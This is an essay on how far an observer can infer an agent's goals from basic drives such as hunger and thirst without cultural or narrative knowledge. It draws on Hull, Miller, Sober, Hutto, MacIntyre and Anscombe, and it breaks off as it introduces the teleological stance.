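# Inferring goals from basic drives, without culture or narrative

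## What a drive is and what it means to infer a purpose from one

Drive-based inference means attributing a goal to an agent based on its behaviour, its physical circumstances and signs of bodily need, without relying on stories, norms or the agent's biography. For example, someone who sees a dog digging in a dry riverbed at noon might infer that it wants water. This requires knowing that dogs lose water in the heat and that riverbeds often hold water below the surface, but not whose dog it is.

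Inferring a purpose from a drive is harder with people. Suppose a woman has eaten nothing since early morning, and late in the afternoon she pushes away a plate of food that a colleague sets in front of her. An observer who knows only about bodies can tell that she is probably hungry, because she has used up energy without replacing it. He also knows that a hungry person with food in reach usually eats, so her refusal needs explaining. Some explanations are available to him: she may be ill, the food may smell off, or she may be afraid of the colleague. He can test these by watching her. If she accepts a different dish, the problem was the food on the first plate.

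Now suppose that she is well, the food is good, and she is fasting for Ramadan. Over several days the observer could notice that she eats after sunset, and from then on he would predict her refusals quite accurately without knowing why she refuses. If she is on hunger strike, the first afternoon looks the same, and nothing in the scene shows her goal, which might be the release of a prisoner.

An observer who knows nothing of a person's culture may be unable to explain even a missed lunch. In *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, Matthen (2023) imagines himself at one in the afternoon, having had only a cup of coffee since seven. He might notice his hunger and eat, be too absorbed in a difficult paper to notice it, or notice it but put off eating because he is due at a doctoral examination. In the last two cases, an observer sees only that he goes without food. He has decided to wait only in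 the last case, and an observer who has never heard of examinations cannot tell why. Young and Brown's *Drives*, an encyclopedia article from the 1960s, gives the more extreme example of the Buddhist monks in Vietnam who burned themselves to death. It attributes their motivation to a complex social situation, not to any physiological drive.

### Drive, set point, goal, function, desire

A drive is an internal state, such as hunger or thirst, that arises from a bodily need and pushes behaviour towards meeting it. No one can observe this state directly. Macmillan's textbook chapter *General Principles of Motivation* explains that psychologists infer it from what the animal does, and that calling an animal hungrier than it was an hour ago means it will work harder, or put up with more discomfort, to get food. A need does not always produce a drive. Young and Brown point out that a body can lack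 something and suffer for it with little or no change in behaviour.

The set point is the level of a bodily variable, such as water or energy, that the organism tends to restore. Bhatia and Loewenstein, in *Drive States*, compare it to the temperature set on a household thermostat, which monitors the current level, compares it with the target and switches on a correction. The comparison is a little too simple, because animals also act before the variable has left its set point. Matthen contrasts shivering, which starts when the body has already cooled, with curling up in cold air, which keeps it from cooling. Hunger at the usual mealtime is often preventive too. An observer who waits for signs of a deficit will miss a good deal of behaviour that serves a set point.

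A goal is the outcome a piece of behaviour aims at, such as a particular apple or waterhole. In Macmillan's example, hunger is the drive that puts a student in the cafeteria queue, and the hamburger is the goal. Strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. The student will queue for a hamburger that tastes like cardboard only if she is very hungry, but she will queue for a really good one even when she is barely hungry. An observer who sees her queueing therefore cannot tell whether she is very hungry and the food is bad or she is mildly hungry and the food is good, without independent evidence of the food's quality or when she last ate.

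In the account of biological function most relevant here, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, a trait's function is the effect that explains, through natural selection, why organisms have the trait. No one has to intend that effect. So hunger is a drive, a particular apple is a goal, and nutrition is the function. A dog eats without knowing that food will restore its energy balance. Hunger can also occur without a shortage of energy. Matthen notes that certain diabetes and antipsychotic drugs cause hunger as a side effect. Clinicians count this as real hunger, but an observer who inferred an energy shortage from the patient's third helping would be wrong.

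Philosophers disagree about what counts as a desire, though they usually define desire by what it does. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person who desires tea will typically make some, feel the urge if she can't, and keep thinking about it. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account on which desire is whatever works together with belief to produce action. Matthen counts hunger as a desire in this sense, arguing that it is simply the desire to eat and gives a person a reason to eat just by occurring, though other reasons can outweigh it. Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, argues, partly from experiments with animals, that basic drives and desires influence action in different ways. This disagreement affects how much an observer learns from knowing that an animal is hungry.

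### Three inferences

The most obvious inference is from a known need to a likely goal. An observer who knows that a rat has had no water since yesterday predicts that it will go for water. Byrnes's *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* compares two experiments that show when this inference works and when it fails. In one, Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The thirsty rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk the sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever. It seems the others had not learned that sugar water is especially good for thirst.

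Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge got what looks like the opposite result with salt. Their rats had never been short of it. The rats learned that when a small stick popped out of the wall, unpleasantly salty water would be squirted into their mouths, and they began to avoid the stick. The experimenters then injected them with chemicals that induce the feeling of severe salt deprivation. When the stick next appeared, the rats ran to it and gnawed it, though they had never tasted salt in that state. Byrnes suspects that timing explains much of the difference, since the salt followed the stick immediately, while the lever was several steps away from the drink.

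Neither result clearly refutes Matthen, since a thirsty rat could want to drink without realising that what the lever delivers would quench its thirst. But while an observer who knows the animal's need can infer the general direction of its behaviour, to infer a particular goal he may also have to know what the animal has eaten or drunk before, and what state it was in at the time. He can't learn this history from the present scene. A record of meals would capture it completely, though, and it contains no norms or plans, so relying on it doesn't make the inference a narrative one.

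A hidden need can also be inferred from behaviour. The best-known case is a boy called D. W. in the medical literature, whose story Macmillan retells from a 1940 report. He began to crave salt at the age of one. He lived on salted crackers, pretzels, olives and pickles, ate salt from the shaker, and cried until his parents gave in. "Salt" was among his first words. At three and a half he entered hospital with other symptoms. The staff put him on the standard diet and refused his demands for salt, and he died within days. The autopsy showed that his adrenal glands were deficient. Without the hormone they should have supplied, his body could not retain salt, and his craving had kept him alive for more than two years.

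Everyone around D. W. saw the behaviour, but nobody drew the inference. Perhaps the cultural explanation came too easily to mind, since plenty of small children like crisps. The inference is not difficult with the right background knowledge. Young and Brown describe how rats die in ten to fifteen days when experimenters remove their adrenal glands, unless they have free access to a salt solution. If they do, they drink several times the normal amount and survive in seemingly good health. A physiologist who saw a rat drink like that would suspect that it was losing salt, even if he knew nothing else about it, because the inference relies on a general fact about mammals.

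People also infer their own goals from their behaviour. They sometimes need to because a person can feel hungry without recognising it, as Matthen's absorbed reader does, or mistake boredom for hunger. Byrnes reports that his children become grumpy rather than hungry after skipping a meal, and are astonished at the first bite by how much they wanted it. tsvibt's *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* goes further and proposes that a person looks back over past behaviour, much of which came from built-in tendencies, asks what a coherent agent would have been trying to achieve by it, and then adopts the answer as a goal. On this hypothesis the inference can create the goal, so there may be no fact about what the person's goal is until they make the guess, whereas the fact about D. W.'s adrenal glands was there whether or not anyone guessed it.

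### Where the idea comes from

Robert Woodworth brought the word "drive" into American psychology in 1918. He borrowed it from mechanics and had in mind the energy that makes a machine go. Clark Hull turned it into a theory. In *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, Hull (1937) observed that people had long credited adaptive behaviour to a special agent called "mind", and he wanted to explain it with laws instead. In his system, as Dewey (2007) summarises it, all motivation begins with a biological need. The need produces an uncomfortable state of arousal, the drive, and the animal acts to get rid of it. The animal then becomes more likely to repeat whatever it was doing when the discomfort eased. Stimuli that regularly accompany a drive can come to arouse a drive of their own, and Hull hoped to use this to extend his theory from hunger and thirst to the rest of motivation.

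Hull, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, a list he drew up in 1949, put this into an equation. The tendency E to make a learned response is a product:

E = D × V × K × J × H

D is drive, V reflects the intensity of the stimulus that triggers the response, K the size of the reward, J the delay before it arrives, and H the strength of the habit. Because the terms are multiplied together, an animal with no drive won't respond, however well it has learned the response.

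Two details in Hull's list complicate using his equation to infer drive from behaviour. First, Hull made drive depend on the hours since the last meal, but it peaks at about 59 hours and then declines as starvation weakens the animal, until at around 100 hours it no longer produces a response. The animal's need is greatest at that point, so an observer who took its stillness for contentment would be wrong. Second, a drive can partly activate habits that an animal learned under a different drive. A rat that learned to press a bar for water may press it somewhat when it is only hungry, and an observer would then wrongly infer thirst.

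Hull's general drive, an all-purpose energy that strengthens whatever response is under way, had critics from early on. Young and Brown cite Robert Bolles, who thought psychologists talked of drive because they did not yet know enough about the stimuli involved. The idea that needs push behaviour survived that criticism better than Hull's equation did, but it could not easily explain why an animal with no apparent needs still explores.

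### Which drives are there?

The usual candidates for primitive drives are hunger, thirst, temperature regulation, avoidance of pain, fear, sex, care of young and curiosity. Everyone includes hunger, thirst and temperature regulation, because each has a bodily variable and something like a set point. There is less agreement about the rest. Macmillan classes sex as a nonregulatory drive, one that serves some purpose other than keeping the body's internal conditions steady, because nobody dies from lack of it. Bhatia and Loewenstein note that fear responds to external threats rather than an internal shortage, and they count drug cravings as drive states too. Matthen groups sleepiness with hunger and thirst, while Macmillan argues that sleep is a safety drive that evolved partly to keep animals out of harm's way during their most dangerous hours.

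Curiosity is the most doubtful drive. Carl Warden measured an exploratory drive in rats with the same apparatus he used for hunger and thirst, an electrified grille that the animal had to cross to reach what it wanted. But Woodworth later argued that an active animal explores without an extra push, much as a young bird flies before it has any use for flying. In *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, a survey of learning machines, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) distinguish reward for food, which depends on there being food, from curiosity, which depends on what the agent has already experienced and can arise anywhere. So an observer who knows that an animal is hungry knows what sort of object to look for near the end of its path, but if the animal is curious, he knows only that the object will be new to it.

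The dispute matters because a long enough list of drives can explain any behavior. Macmillan includes social drives for friendship, acceptance and approval. An observer could therefore say that the woman who pushed away her plate was satisfying her drive for acceptance, but he would have learned almost nothing, because he still wouldn't know why going hungry should win her acceptance. Inferring a goal from a drive is informative only when the drive itself narrows down the goal. Hunger and thirst do this well, and fear and care of young do it tolerably when the observer can see the threat or the infant.

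### The question

The question is how far an observer can infer an agent's goals without using cultural or narrative information. This restricts only the information used in the inference, so the observer can still have a culture. An anthropologist can make a purely drive-based inference about a stranger, provided she uses nothing she knows about the stranger's customs or past. Infants and jays are useful to experimenters because they have no such knowledge to set aside, but if either succeeded, that would not show that adults reason in the same way. The agent can have a culture too. Hunger and thirst have the same metabolic basis in every society, which is why an inference from them has some chance of being right about a complete stranger.

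The border between inferring a goal from a drive and inferring it from culture is not perfectly sharp. Macmillan's hungry student stands in a cafeteria queue, and an observer has to know something about cafeterias to see the queue as a way of getting food. He could learn this by watching, if people who join the back of the line keep coming away from the front with plates. This would be a regularity about where food comes from, the same kind of fact as the water under the riverbed, and he could use it without knowing what the students think they owe one another by standing in line.

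## When behaviour justifies positing a drive

No one can observe a drive directly, so someone who watches a water-deprived rat drink could learn that drinking follows deprivation without positing thirst. In 1959, the American psychologist Neal Miller published the best-known argument for positing it, which is based on counting. *Neal E. Miller* (Coons, 2014) describes him as above all an experimentalist.

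### Nine links or six

Miller considered three ways of making a rat drink. An experimenter can withhold water for some hours, feed the rat dry food, which takes water to digest, or inject it with a strong salt solution, which draws water out of its cells. Miller also considered three ways to measure the effect. If the rat has learned to press a bar that occasionally delivers a little water, the experimenter can count its presses. The experimenter can also measure how much the rat drinks when water is freely available, or how much bitter quinine must be added to the water before the rat stops drinking.

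An account that posits nothing unobserved has to link each treatment to each measure separately. Hours without water, dry food and salt each affect lever pressing, the volume drunk and tolerance of quinine, which makes nine links. If each treatment instead raises thirst, and thirst raises each behaviour, six links are enough, three into thirst and three out of it.

With n causes and m effects, the comparison is between n × m links and n + m. The saving is

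nm − (n + m) = (n − 1)(m − 1) − 1

With ten causes and ten effects, positing thirst reduces the number of links from 100 to 20. With two of each, there are four links either way, but positing thirst adds an unobserved state. With one of each, it also adds a link. An observer who watches a single dog dig in a riverbed on a single hot day is in this last position, so any justification he has for speaking of thirst comes from what he knows about other dogs and other mammals.

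Positing thirst also helps an observer predict behaviour in new circumstances. Suppose he discovers that a hot room makes rats drink more. If he infers that heat makes them thirsty, he can predict that they will also press faster and tolerate more quinine, though he has never seen them do either in a hot room. If he didn't posit thirst, he would have to learn the effect of heat on each of the three behaviours separately.

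That expectation could turn out wrong, because the six-link scheme rules out results that the nine-link scheme allows. If all the influence passes through one variable, two treatments that make a rat equally thirsty must have the same effect on everything thirst affects. Suppose twelve hours without water and a certain dose of salt each lead a rat to drink ten millilitres. Unless ten millilitres is all it can hold, it should press the lever equally fast after either treatment. If it presses half as fast after the salt, thirst alone can't account for both results. With nine separate links, adjusting one of them could accommodate this result or any other.

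Miller's own measures of drive agreed only some of the time. In 1957 Miller, Sampliner and Woodrow compared water that rats drank by mouth with the same amount delivered through a tube into the stomach. Water by either route reduced both how much the rats drank afterwards and how fast they pressed a bar for more, and water by mouth reduced both further. The measures of hunger disagreed in a 1950 study, in which Miller, Bailey and Stevenson damaged part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, in a group of rats. The rats overate, which suggested more hunger than normal, but they also pressed a bar for food less than normal rats did and were put off eating by less quinine, which suggested less. Miller also warned against using food intake alone to measure hunger in undamaged animals, since after a long fast meal size can level off while willingness to work for food keeps rising.

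The levelling off is compatible with a single drive, because a stomach holds only so much and hunger could keep rising while the meal stays the same size. The damaged rats are harder to explain, because a single drive that increases both eating and pressing can't raise one and lower the other. Either the damage affected something besides hunger, such as whatever ends a meal, or "hunger" refers to at least two states. A theorist can keep the single drive by adding a direct link from the damage to eating, and one extra link adds little complexity. But if every discrepancy needs another link, the theory will soon be back to nine links.

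### A summary of data or a hidden state

MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) had already asked what psychologists commit themselves to when they posit a drive. They compared electrical resistance with the electron. Stating a wire's resistance only specifies how much current will flow at a given voltage. Physicists infer electrons, and a statement about electrons could be false even if every measurement that led to it was correct. MacCorquodale and Meehl proposed reserving "intervening variable" for concepts like resistance and calling concepts like the electron "hypothetical constructs". Most later writers have ignored this proposal and use "intervening variable" for any unobserved state between causes and effects.

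The distinction applies to thirst. If "thirst" is only a name for the combined effect of Miller's treatments on his three measures, anyone who accepts those regularities has accepted thirst, and the only remaining question is whether the name is convenient. MacCorquodale and Meehl use an equation of Hull's to show how little the choice of name matters. The equation makes the strength of a habit depend on four measurable quantities, and they point out that its terms could be grouped into fifteen alternative sets of intervening variables, all equivalent. But if thirst is a state of the animal's body, the claim about that state could be false even if all of Miller's regularities held.

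Even a drive that only summarises observations implies something testable when there is more than one way to measure it, because the measures have to agree. A physicist can measure an electric current by the silver it deposits or by how far it deflects a needle, and no definition guarantees that the two results will match. MacCorquodale and Meehl noticed that Hull had made this kind of commitment. He treated the speed of a response, its probability and its persistence after rewards stop as measures of a single quantity, so they had to be perfectly correlated apart from random variation and measurement error. Anyone who uses Miller's three measures to measure a single thirst makes the same commitment.

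An observer who only wants to predict where the dog will go next can use a summary of its behaviour. If he says that the dog is digging because it is thirsty, he is making the stronger claim that something in the dog causes it to dig.

### The observer's own diagram

Miller's diagram describes the rat, while Whiten (1996), in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, considers an animal that observes others. In this literature, mind-reading means representing the mental states of others, and behaviour-reading means responding to observable cues without representing those states. Whiten pointed out that a mind-reader, lacking telepathy, has only behaviour and its surroundings to go on. Mind-reading must therefore be a special way of reading behaviour, and it is difficult to say what makes it special.

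Whiten's answer used intervening variables. A chimpanzee might learn a separate connection between each thing it sees another chimpanzee do and each thing the other does next. Or it might connect all the cues to one state, such as having seen the food, and connect that state to all the later actions. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Andrew Whiten's When Does Smart Behavior-Reading Become Mind-Reading*, explains that Whiten found a behaviourist alternative at every level of sophistication, but thought the explanation with mental states became the simpler one as the number of connections grew. The same reasoning applies to wants, and researchers have tried to test this in jays.

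The rat's thirst and an observer's idea of thirst are different variables, and either can exist without the other. A rat alone in its cage can be thirsty. An observer can also think of a rat as thirsty, and often predict its behaviour well, even if nine unconnected mechanisms are producing that behaviour.

Both sides of the debate over chimpanzee mind-reading appeal to simplicity and draw opposite conclusions from it, as Sober (2018) remarks in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, deny that assuming mind-reading makes the explanation simpler. A chimpanzee has to notice the other's posture and gaze in any case, so on their view attributing a mental state adds a step. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call argued that one mind-reading ability explains many experiments, while behaviour reading needs a new rule for each. Fletcher and Carruthers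 counted at least nine such rules in a leading behaviour-reading account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024).

### When the two models predict different things

In *Black box inference* (1998), the philosopher of science Elliott Sober proposes an empirical procedure for testing a model that contains an intervening variable against one that doesn't. In a later summary, he explains that if a stimulus leads to a single response, inserting one state between them, or two, or none, makes no difference to the observed frequencies. He concludes that such data can't be used to choose between the models. But when one stimulus leads to two responses, a model in which both pass through a shared state can predict a different pattern from a model in which each has its own link to the stimulus.

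A small example with invented numbers shows how. Take 100 rats, all of which have gone twelve hours without water, and record whether each one presses the bar fast and whether it accepts bitter water. Suppose that half the rats do each. On the thirst model, twelve hours leaves half the rats thirsty and half not, because their bodies differ. A thirsty rat has a 90 per cent chance of pressing fast and, independently, a 90 per cent chance of accepting the bitter water. For a rat that isn't thirsty, each chance is 10 per cent. The proportion that do both is then

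0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

In the separate-links model, deprivation gives each rat a 50 per cent chance of pressing fast and an independent 50 per cent chance of accepting the bitter water, so 25 per cent of the rats do both.

| Expected out of 100 rats | Through thirst | Separate links |
|---|---|---|
| Press fast and accept bitter water | 41 | 25 |
| Press fast only | 9 | 25 |
| Accept bitter water only | 9 | 25 |
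| Neither | 41 | 25 |

Both models fit the fact that half the rats press fast and half accept the bitter water. They differ in whether the same rats tend to do both. Sober uses the rule that evidence favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable. If eight of ten rats did both or neither, and two did only one, that result would be almost seven times as probable under the thirst model as under the other.

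The test fails if the shared state doesn't vary. If twelve hours had made every rat thirsty, each model would have predicted that 81 rats would do both, and we could not have used the data to tell the models apart. A correlation can also have a cause other than thirst. A few sick rats would produce one if their illness made them press slowly and refuse bitter water.

Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, describes how Sober would apply the idea to chimpanzees. In two experiments by Alicia Melis and colleagues, chimpanzees trying to steal food from a human competitor preferred an opaque tunnel to a transparent one, and a quiet trapdoor to a noisy one. Sober would give the same animals both problems in quick succession. A chimpanzee that thinks about what the competitor will notice should tend to get both right or both wrong. If it instead follows unrelated rules about tunnels and noise,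 success on one problem should not predict success on the other, once the situation is held constant.

Andrews doubts that this would separate mind-readers from behaviour readers. A chimpanzee could group being seen and being heard as ways of being detected, and detection need not involve a mind, since litmus paper detects acid. A behaviour reader with that concept would do well or badly on both tasks together, just as a mind-reader would. She notes that this hardly matters on Whiten's weaker standard, which any intervening variable between stimulus and response would meet. Hayley Clatterbuck, in *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015), agrees that Sober's approach does not answer the sceptics, but thinks that simplicity could still matter to the chimpanzee itself. Statisticians have shown that a model with fewer adjustable parameters can predict new data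 better if it fits the old data well enough. On her account, an animal that represented others' minds could have this advantage.

Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, objects that the sceptics produce alternative explanations too easily. She imagines weighing a runner before and after a marathon on scales that register only changes of a kilogram or more. An unchanged reading is consistent with the claim that the runner lost less than half a kilogram, but it isn't evidence for the claim, because the scales would have shown the same reading if the claim were false. She argues that data support a hypothesis only if the test could have shown it to be false. By that standard, the results give little support to nine separate links fitted to them afterwards, whereas each new measure an experimenter adds could show the thirst model to be false.

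Andrews's objection applies to drives in one respect. A correlation between lever pressing and drinking bitter water is good evidence that the two share a cause, but that cause might be general excitement. An observer has to know what increases it and which behaviours it doesn't affect before calling it thirst.

### Thirst without stored energy

Konrad Lorenz, a founder of ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, suggested in 1950 that each instinctive activity is driven by its own energy, which builds up like water filling a tank and drains away when the animal performs the activity. Robert Hinde, a British ethologist, argued over the following decade that such models explain nothing. Nobody had measured the energy, and theorists gave it whatever properties the behaviour seemed to require. Animals also often stop an activity because of what they then see, feel or taste, whether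 or not anything has drained away. Lorenz's model has trouble explaining why the rats that received water through a tube drank less afterwards, since they had not performed the act of drinking and nothing should have drained from the tank.

MacCorquodale and Meehl had made a similar complaint about Freud's libido. A writer introduces it as a general name for sexual needs, and some pages later describes it as flowing, being dammed up and turning into anxiety. They objected that the writer never announces these properties and that the nervous system has no channels for such a fluid, not that libido is unobservable. William Verplanck, in *A Glossary Of Some Terms Used In The Objective Science of Behavior*, warns more generally that people who overlook the difference between a label and a theory turn labels into explanations.

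Hinde's criticism applies to the tank model, but a drive can be defined without it. According to MacCorquodale and Meehl, B. F. Skinner defined emotion as a state of the organism, specified only by the stimuli that produce it and its effects on the strength of responses. Thirst can be defined the same way, as the state that dry food, salt and lack of water increase, that water reduces, and that makes an animal work for water, drink more of it and tolerate a worse taste. This definition leaves open what the state consists of, which physiologists can determine later.

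The definition also avoids circularity. Saying that a rat drinks because it is thirsty would explain nothing if drinking were the only sign of thirst. But an experimenter can infer thirst from the dose of salt a rat received and how much quinine it accepts in its water, then predict how fast it will press the bar before measuring the rate.

An experimenter can therefore justify positing a drive by varying the deprivation in several ways and checking whether several behaviours change together. For thirst, he would withhold water from some rats, give dry food to others and inject others with salt, adjusting the amounts until all three groups drank the same amount, and less than the most a rat can hold. He would then compare how fast they pressed a bar for water and how much quinine they accepted in it. If the groups differed, thirst could not be the only thing linking the treatments to the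 behaviour. If they matched, he would let the rats drink and check that both measures fell. He would also measure a behaviour that thirst should not increase, such as pressing a second bar for dry food. If the rats pressed that bar faster too, he would have found something more like Hull's all-purpose drive than thirst.

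## Whether understanding an action requires a story

An observer who has good evidence that a man is thirsty can predict that he will go to the tap. Some philosophers would say the observer does not yet understand the man's action. They hold that understanding a person's action means knowing his reason for it, and that people need stories either to learn what reasons are or to find out which reason someone had. If they are right, drive-based inference might work well for dogs but reveal rather little about people.

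### What children learn from stories

The philosopher Daniel Hutto, in *The Narrative Practice Hypothesis* (2007), defines acting for a reason as being led to act by a desire and a belief that fit together. If a man eats yoghurt at breakfast because he wants to be healthy and believes that yoghurt will make him healthy, that pair is his reason. Knowing only that he likes yoghurt is not enough to give his reason. Hutto calls explaining actions by such pairs "folk psychology", and he wants to know how children learn it.

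Hutto's next premise is that children understand desires and beliefs before they understand reasons. At about two, they know that different people want different things, and they can use what someone likes to predict what she will do. They come to understand belief later, which psychologists test with a well-known task by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. Children and a puppet called Maxi watch biscuits go into a cupboard. Maxi leaves, an experimenter moves the biscuits to another cupboard, and the children have to say where Maxi will think they are. Hutto argues that passing this test shows only that a child understands false belief, though psychologists often treat it as the last step towards understanding minds. He cites research in which five-year-olds could not use simple false beliefs to draw further conclusions about people's points of view.

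This premise is hardest to defend for versions of the test that ask where Maxi will look, because a child who answers correctly seems to have combined what Maxi wants with what he believes. Hutto could say that the child is following the simple rule that people look for a thing where they think it is, and doesn't yet see the belief and the desire as Maxi's reason for looking there.

According to Hutto, young children don't know how beliefs and desires work together, or how to allow for a person's character, history and circumstances. Stories show both in use. Little Red Riding Hood wants her grandmother to feel better and thinks a basket of treats will help, so she carries one through the woods. Later she runs away because she knows that wolves hurt people. The adult reading the story asks why she did these things and corrects the child's answers. After enough stories, the child has learned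 the pattern from examples, without being told a rule. Hutto concludes that this is how children normally learn folk psychology. He allows that there are other ways, since some autistic people seem to work out explicit rules by observation and memorise them.

Hutto also questions the more popular theory that children inherit a mechanism for working out what others think. He doubts that evolution produced one to predict behaviour, because adults use folk psychology less than philosophers suppose and are bad at it as outside observers. In routine situations, we can already predict what people will do from social roles and rules. When someone does something odd, an outsider's guess at the reason is often wrong, and it is better to ask. This is also a problem for inferring goals from drives, because the observer is always guessing from outside.

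Still, Hutto thinks creatures can do a good deal without stories. He thinks infants recognise what others are doing and respond to it without attributing beliefs or desires, and that adults do the same most of the time. When he denies that chimpanzees and birds are folk psychologists, he means that they don't understand reasons. He doesn't think an animal would need stories to tell that another wanted water and predict where it would go.

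### Whether the stories do the teaching

In *Folk Psychological Narratives*, a review of the book in which Hutto developed his hypothesis, Deborah Tollefsen doubts that most children get the storytelling he describes. Hutto admits that he has no precise data on how many such stories children hear. Tollefsen also found few reasons in her own children's books. The books about the monkey Curious George describe what George did next, but seldom the desires and beliefs that led him to do it. She argues that if a child learns about reasons because an adult keeps asking why George climbed the tree, the child is learning from the conversation, and the book only prompts it. Hutto can accept some of this, since he counts casual talk about why people act as storytelling. But the more kinds of talk he counts, the less his hypothesis differs from the claim that children learn about reasons by talking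 with people.

If people learn to understand minds from stories, there might be societies whose stories don't teach it. Pierre Jacob, in *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, points out that nobody has found a population of healthy adults who cannot ascribe beliefs, intentions and desires. He was responding to Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith, who had compared learning to read minds with learning to read print, but his point also bears on Hutto. The order in which children learn does vary between cultures. Heyes and Frith cite studies by Shahaeian and colleagues in which children in Australia and the United States could explain that people hold different beliefs before they could explain that a person who hasn't seen something doesn't know about it. Children in China and Iran learned these in the opposite order.

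Stories that explain actions by what people think and want are more common in Western cultures than in Eastern ones, and this difference goes along with differences in how children come to understand false belief. Hutto's hypothesis would predict this correlation, but so would the theory that children pass false-belief tests once they have learned words such as "think", which they can pick up from stories or elsewhere.

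Hutto has two replies. The first is that false-belief tests measure whether children understand belief, while his hypothesis is about reasons, so it could be true even if adults everywhere ascribe beliefs. The second is that he expects variation between cultures. In passages Tollefsen quotes, he maintains that most cultures give children enough stories, and that people will explain actions about equally well wherever storytelling is alike. These replies are consistent, but they make the hypothesis hard to test. Unless someone measures how much storytelling children get, Hutto can attribute differences between cultures to different stories and similarities to similar ones.

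### The man digging

Alasdair MacIntyre made a stronger claim in *After Virtue* (1981), about what an observer must know of the person he is watching rather than how he learned to understand reasons, which is the subject of Hutto's hypothesis. A man at work in his garden could truthfully be described as digging, gardening, taking exercise, preparing for winter or pleasing his wife. To explain his behaviour, we have to know which of these he mainly intends. MacIntyre's test is to ask what the man would do if his beliefs were different. If he would stop on learning that his gardening no longer pleased his wife, then pleasing her was his main intention.

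MacIntyre then argues that each intention makes sense only in a setting. Preparing the garden for winter belongs to the yearly round of a household, and pleasing a wife belongs to a marriage. Households and marriages have histories, so anyone who says what the man is doing has begun to tell part of a history. MacIntyre concludes that we cannot identify behaviour before knowing about intentions, beliefs and settings. According to First Things' *The Virtues of Alasdair MacIntyre*, much of his philosophy depends on the related claim that the idea of an intelligible action is more basic than the idea of an action.

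He illustrates this with a young man at a bus stop who suddenly tells the stranger beside him the Latin name of the common wild duck. The stranger understands the sentence but not why the young man said it. The young man might have mistaken him for someone who asked about ducks the day before, his therapist might have told him to practise talking to strangers, or he might be a spy giving a password. Learning only that he had a familiar kind of purpose would not help. If he explains that he was answering a question, but agrees that nobody asked one, we are as puzzled as before.

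One could object that the observer adds the story afterwards. MacIntyre discusses this in a passage transcribed by the blogger JAGL (2020) in *Enacted Narratives, Intelligibility and Narrative Embedding*. Louis Mink had argued that people tell stories but do not live them, because a hope counts as unfulfilled, or a battle as decisive, only in retrospect. MacIntyre accepts the point about retrospect but replies that people judge their hopes and partings with hindsight while they are still living, whether or not anyone writes about them. He also thinks that people act with some picture of the future in mind. That seems right about the man who gardens to please his wife, but it is less obvious that a man gulping water pictures any future beyond the next mouthful.

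An observer who knew nothing of the digger's history could also learn more than MacIntyre suggests, because he could apply MacIntyre's own test by watching whether the man digs when the woman is away and whether he stops when she frowns. If the man digs only when she is there to be pleased, the observer has identified pleasing her as the goal without having the concept of a wife. Preparing for winter doesn't always require a household with a history either, since squirrels also prepare for winter. But in another of MacIntyre's examples, a man is writing a sentence to finish a book, and finishing the book to get tenure. An observer who had never heard of tenure could not discover that goal by watching him write.

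MacIntyre meant his claim only for human beings, since we can ask them to account for what they do. He also changed his mind about biology. *Life's journeys* (Mela, 2024) quotes his early remark that a man with "nothing but a biological nature" is a creature "of whom we know nothing". He later called it a mistake to have explained the human good in purely social terms. He now held that practices and traditions can work as they do only because human beings have an end that comes from their specific nature. This allows an observer to know something about what a person needs before knowing which society she belongs to, though it doesn't make stories unnecessary.

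### A saucer of mud

In Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man says he wants a saucer of mud. Asked what for, he replies that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. Anscombe thought that anyone who took him seriously would go on asking what was desirable about it. Until he gives some answer, perhaps that the mud is a symbol or that he enjoys the feel of it, we can't make sense of his wanting it. As *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes her, a man has to see what he wants "under the aspect of some good". He may be wrong that the thing has this good quality, but the quality has to be a real kind of good.

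Questions about why someone did something normally end when the answer is hunger. If a woman wants a sandwich because she is hungry, it would be odd to ask what is good about eating when one is hungry. In *True Believers* (1981), Daniel Dennett lists food among the basic desires that we attribute to people from the start, along with survival, comfort and freedom from pain, and observes that mentioning any of them usually ends a series of "why?" questions.

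*Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, a forthcoming paper, argues that to want something is simply to lack it and need it, and that what a thing needs depends on what it is to be a good thing of its kind. On this account, a hungry woman's want would be intelligible because human beings need food, whatever she thought about it. The account has trouble with the patients in Matthen's example whose drugs make them hungry. They may lack nothing they need, so it is unclear in what sense they want the third helping.

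The case of the boy D. W. shows that an observer can sometimes answer Anscombe's question when the agent can't. At three, he could hardly have explained what was good about salt. He could perhaps have said that it tasted nice, and Anscombe would have accepted that, since pleasure is a kind of good. But a physiologist could have given a better answer, which is that he needed extra salt because his body could not retain it.

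*A Criticism of Alasdair MacIntyre's Account of Narrative Identity* (Abedi Renani, Hasanzadeh and Sarparast Sadat, 2022) describes an example MacIntyre gave in 1986, in which a person engaged in research eats the last fruit of a species because he is hungry. Eating a fruit out of hunger makes sense in ordinary life, but on MacIntyre's view a colleague would find this act unintelligible, because hunger is not a good reason for it in the middle of that research. But the colleague would know that the man ate because he was hungry. The colleague would be baffled that he acted on his hunger when the fruit was irreplaceable and other food was presumably available.

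### Goals without stories

Gergely Csibra and György Gergely proposed a way to explain behaviour that requires no story and no knowledge of the agent's mind, and psychologists have since tested it on infants. In this teleological stance, an observer considers an outcome, an action and the physical constraints, and asks whether the action is an efficient way to reach the outcome within them. Stephen Butterfill, in his lecture *The Teleological Stance*, rewrites the proposal as an argument with five premises. Applied to the dog in the dry riverbed, it goes like this:

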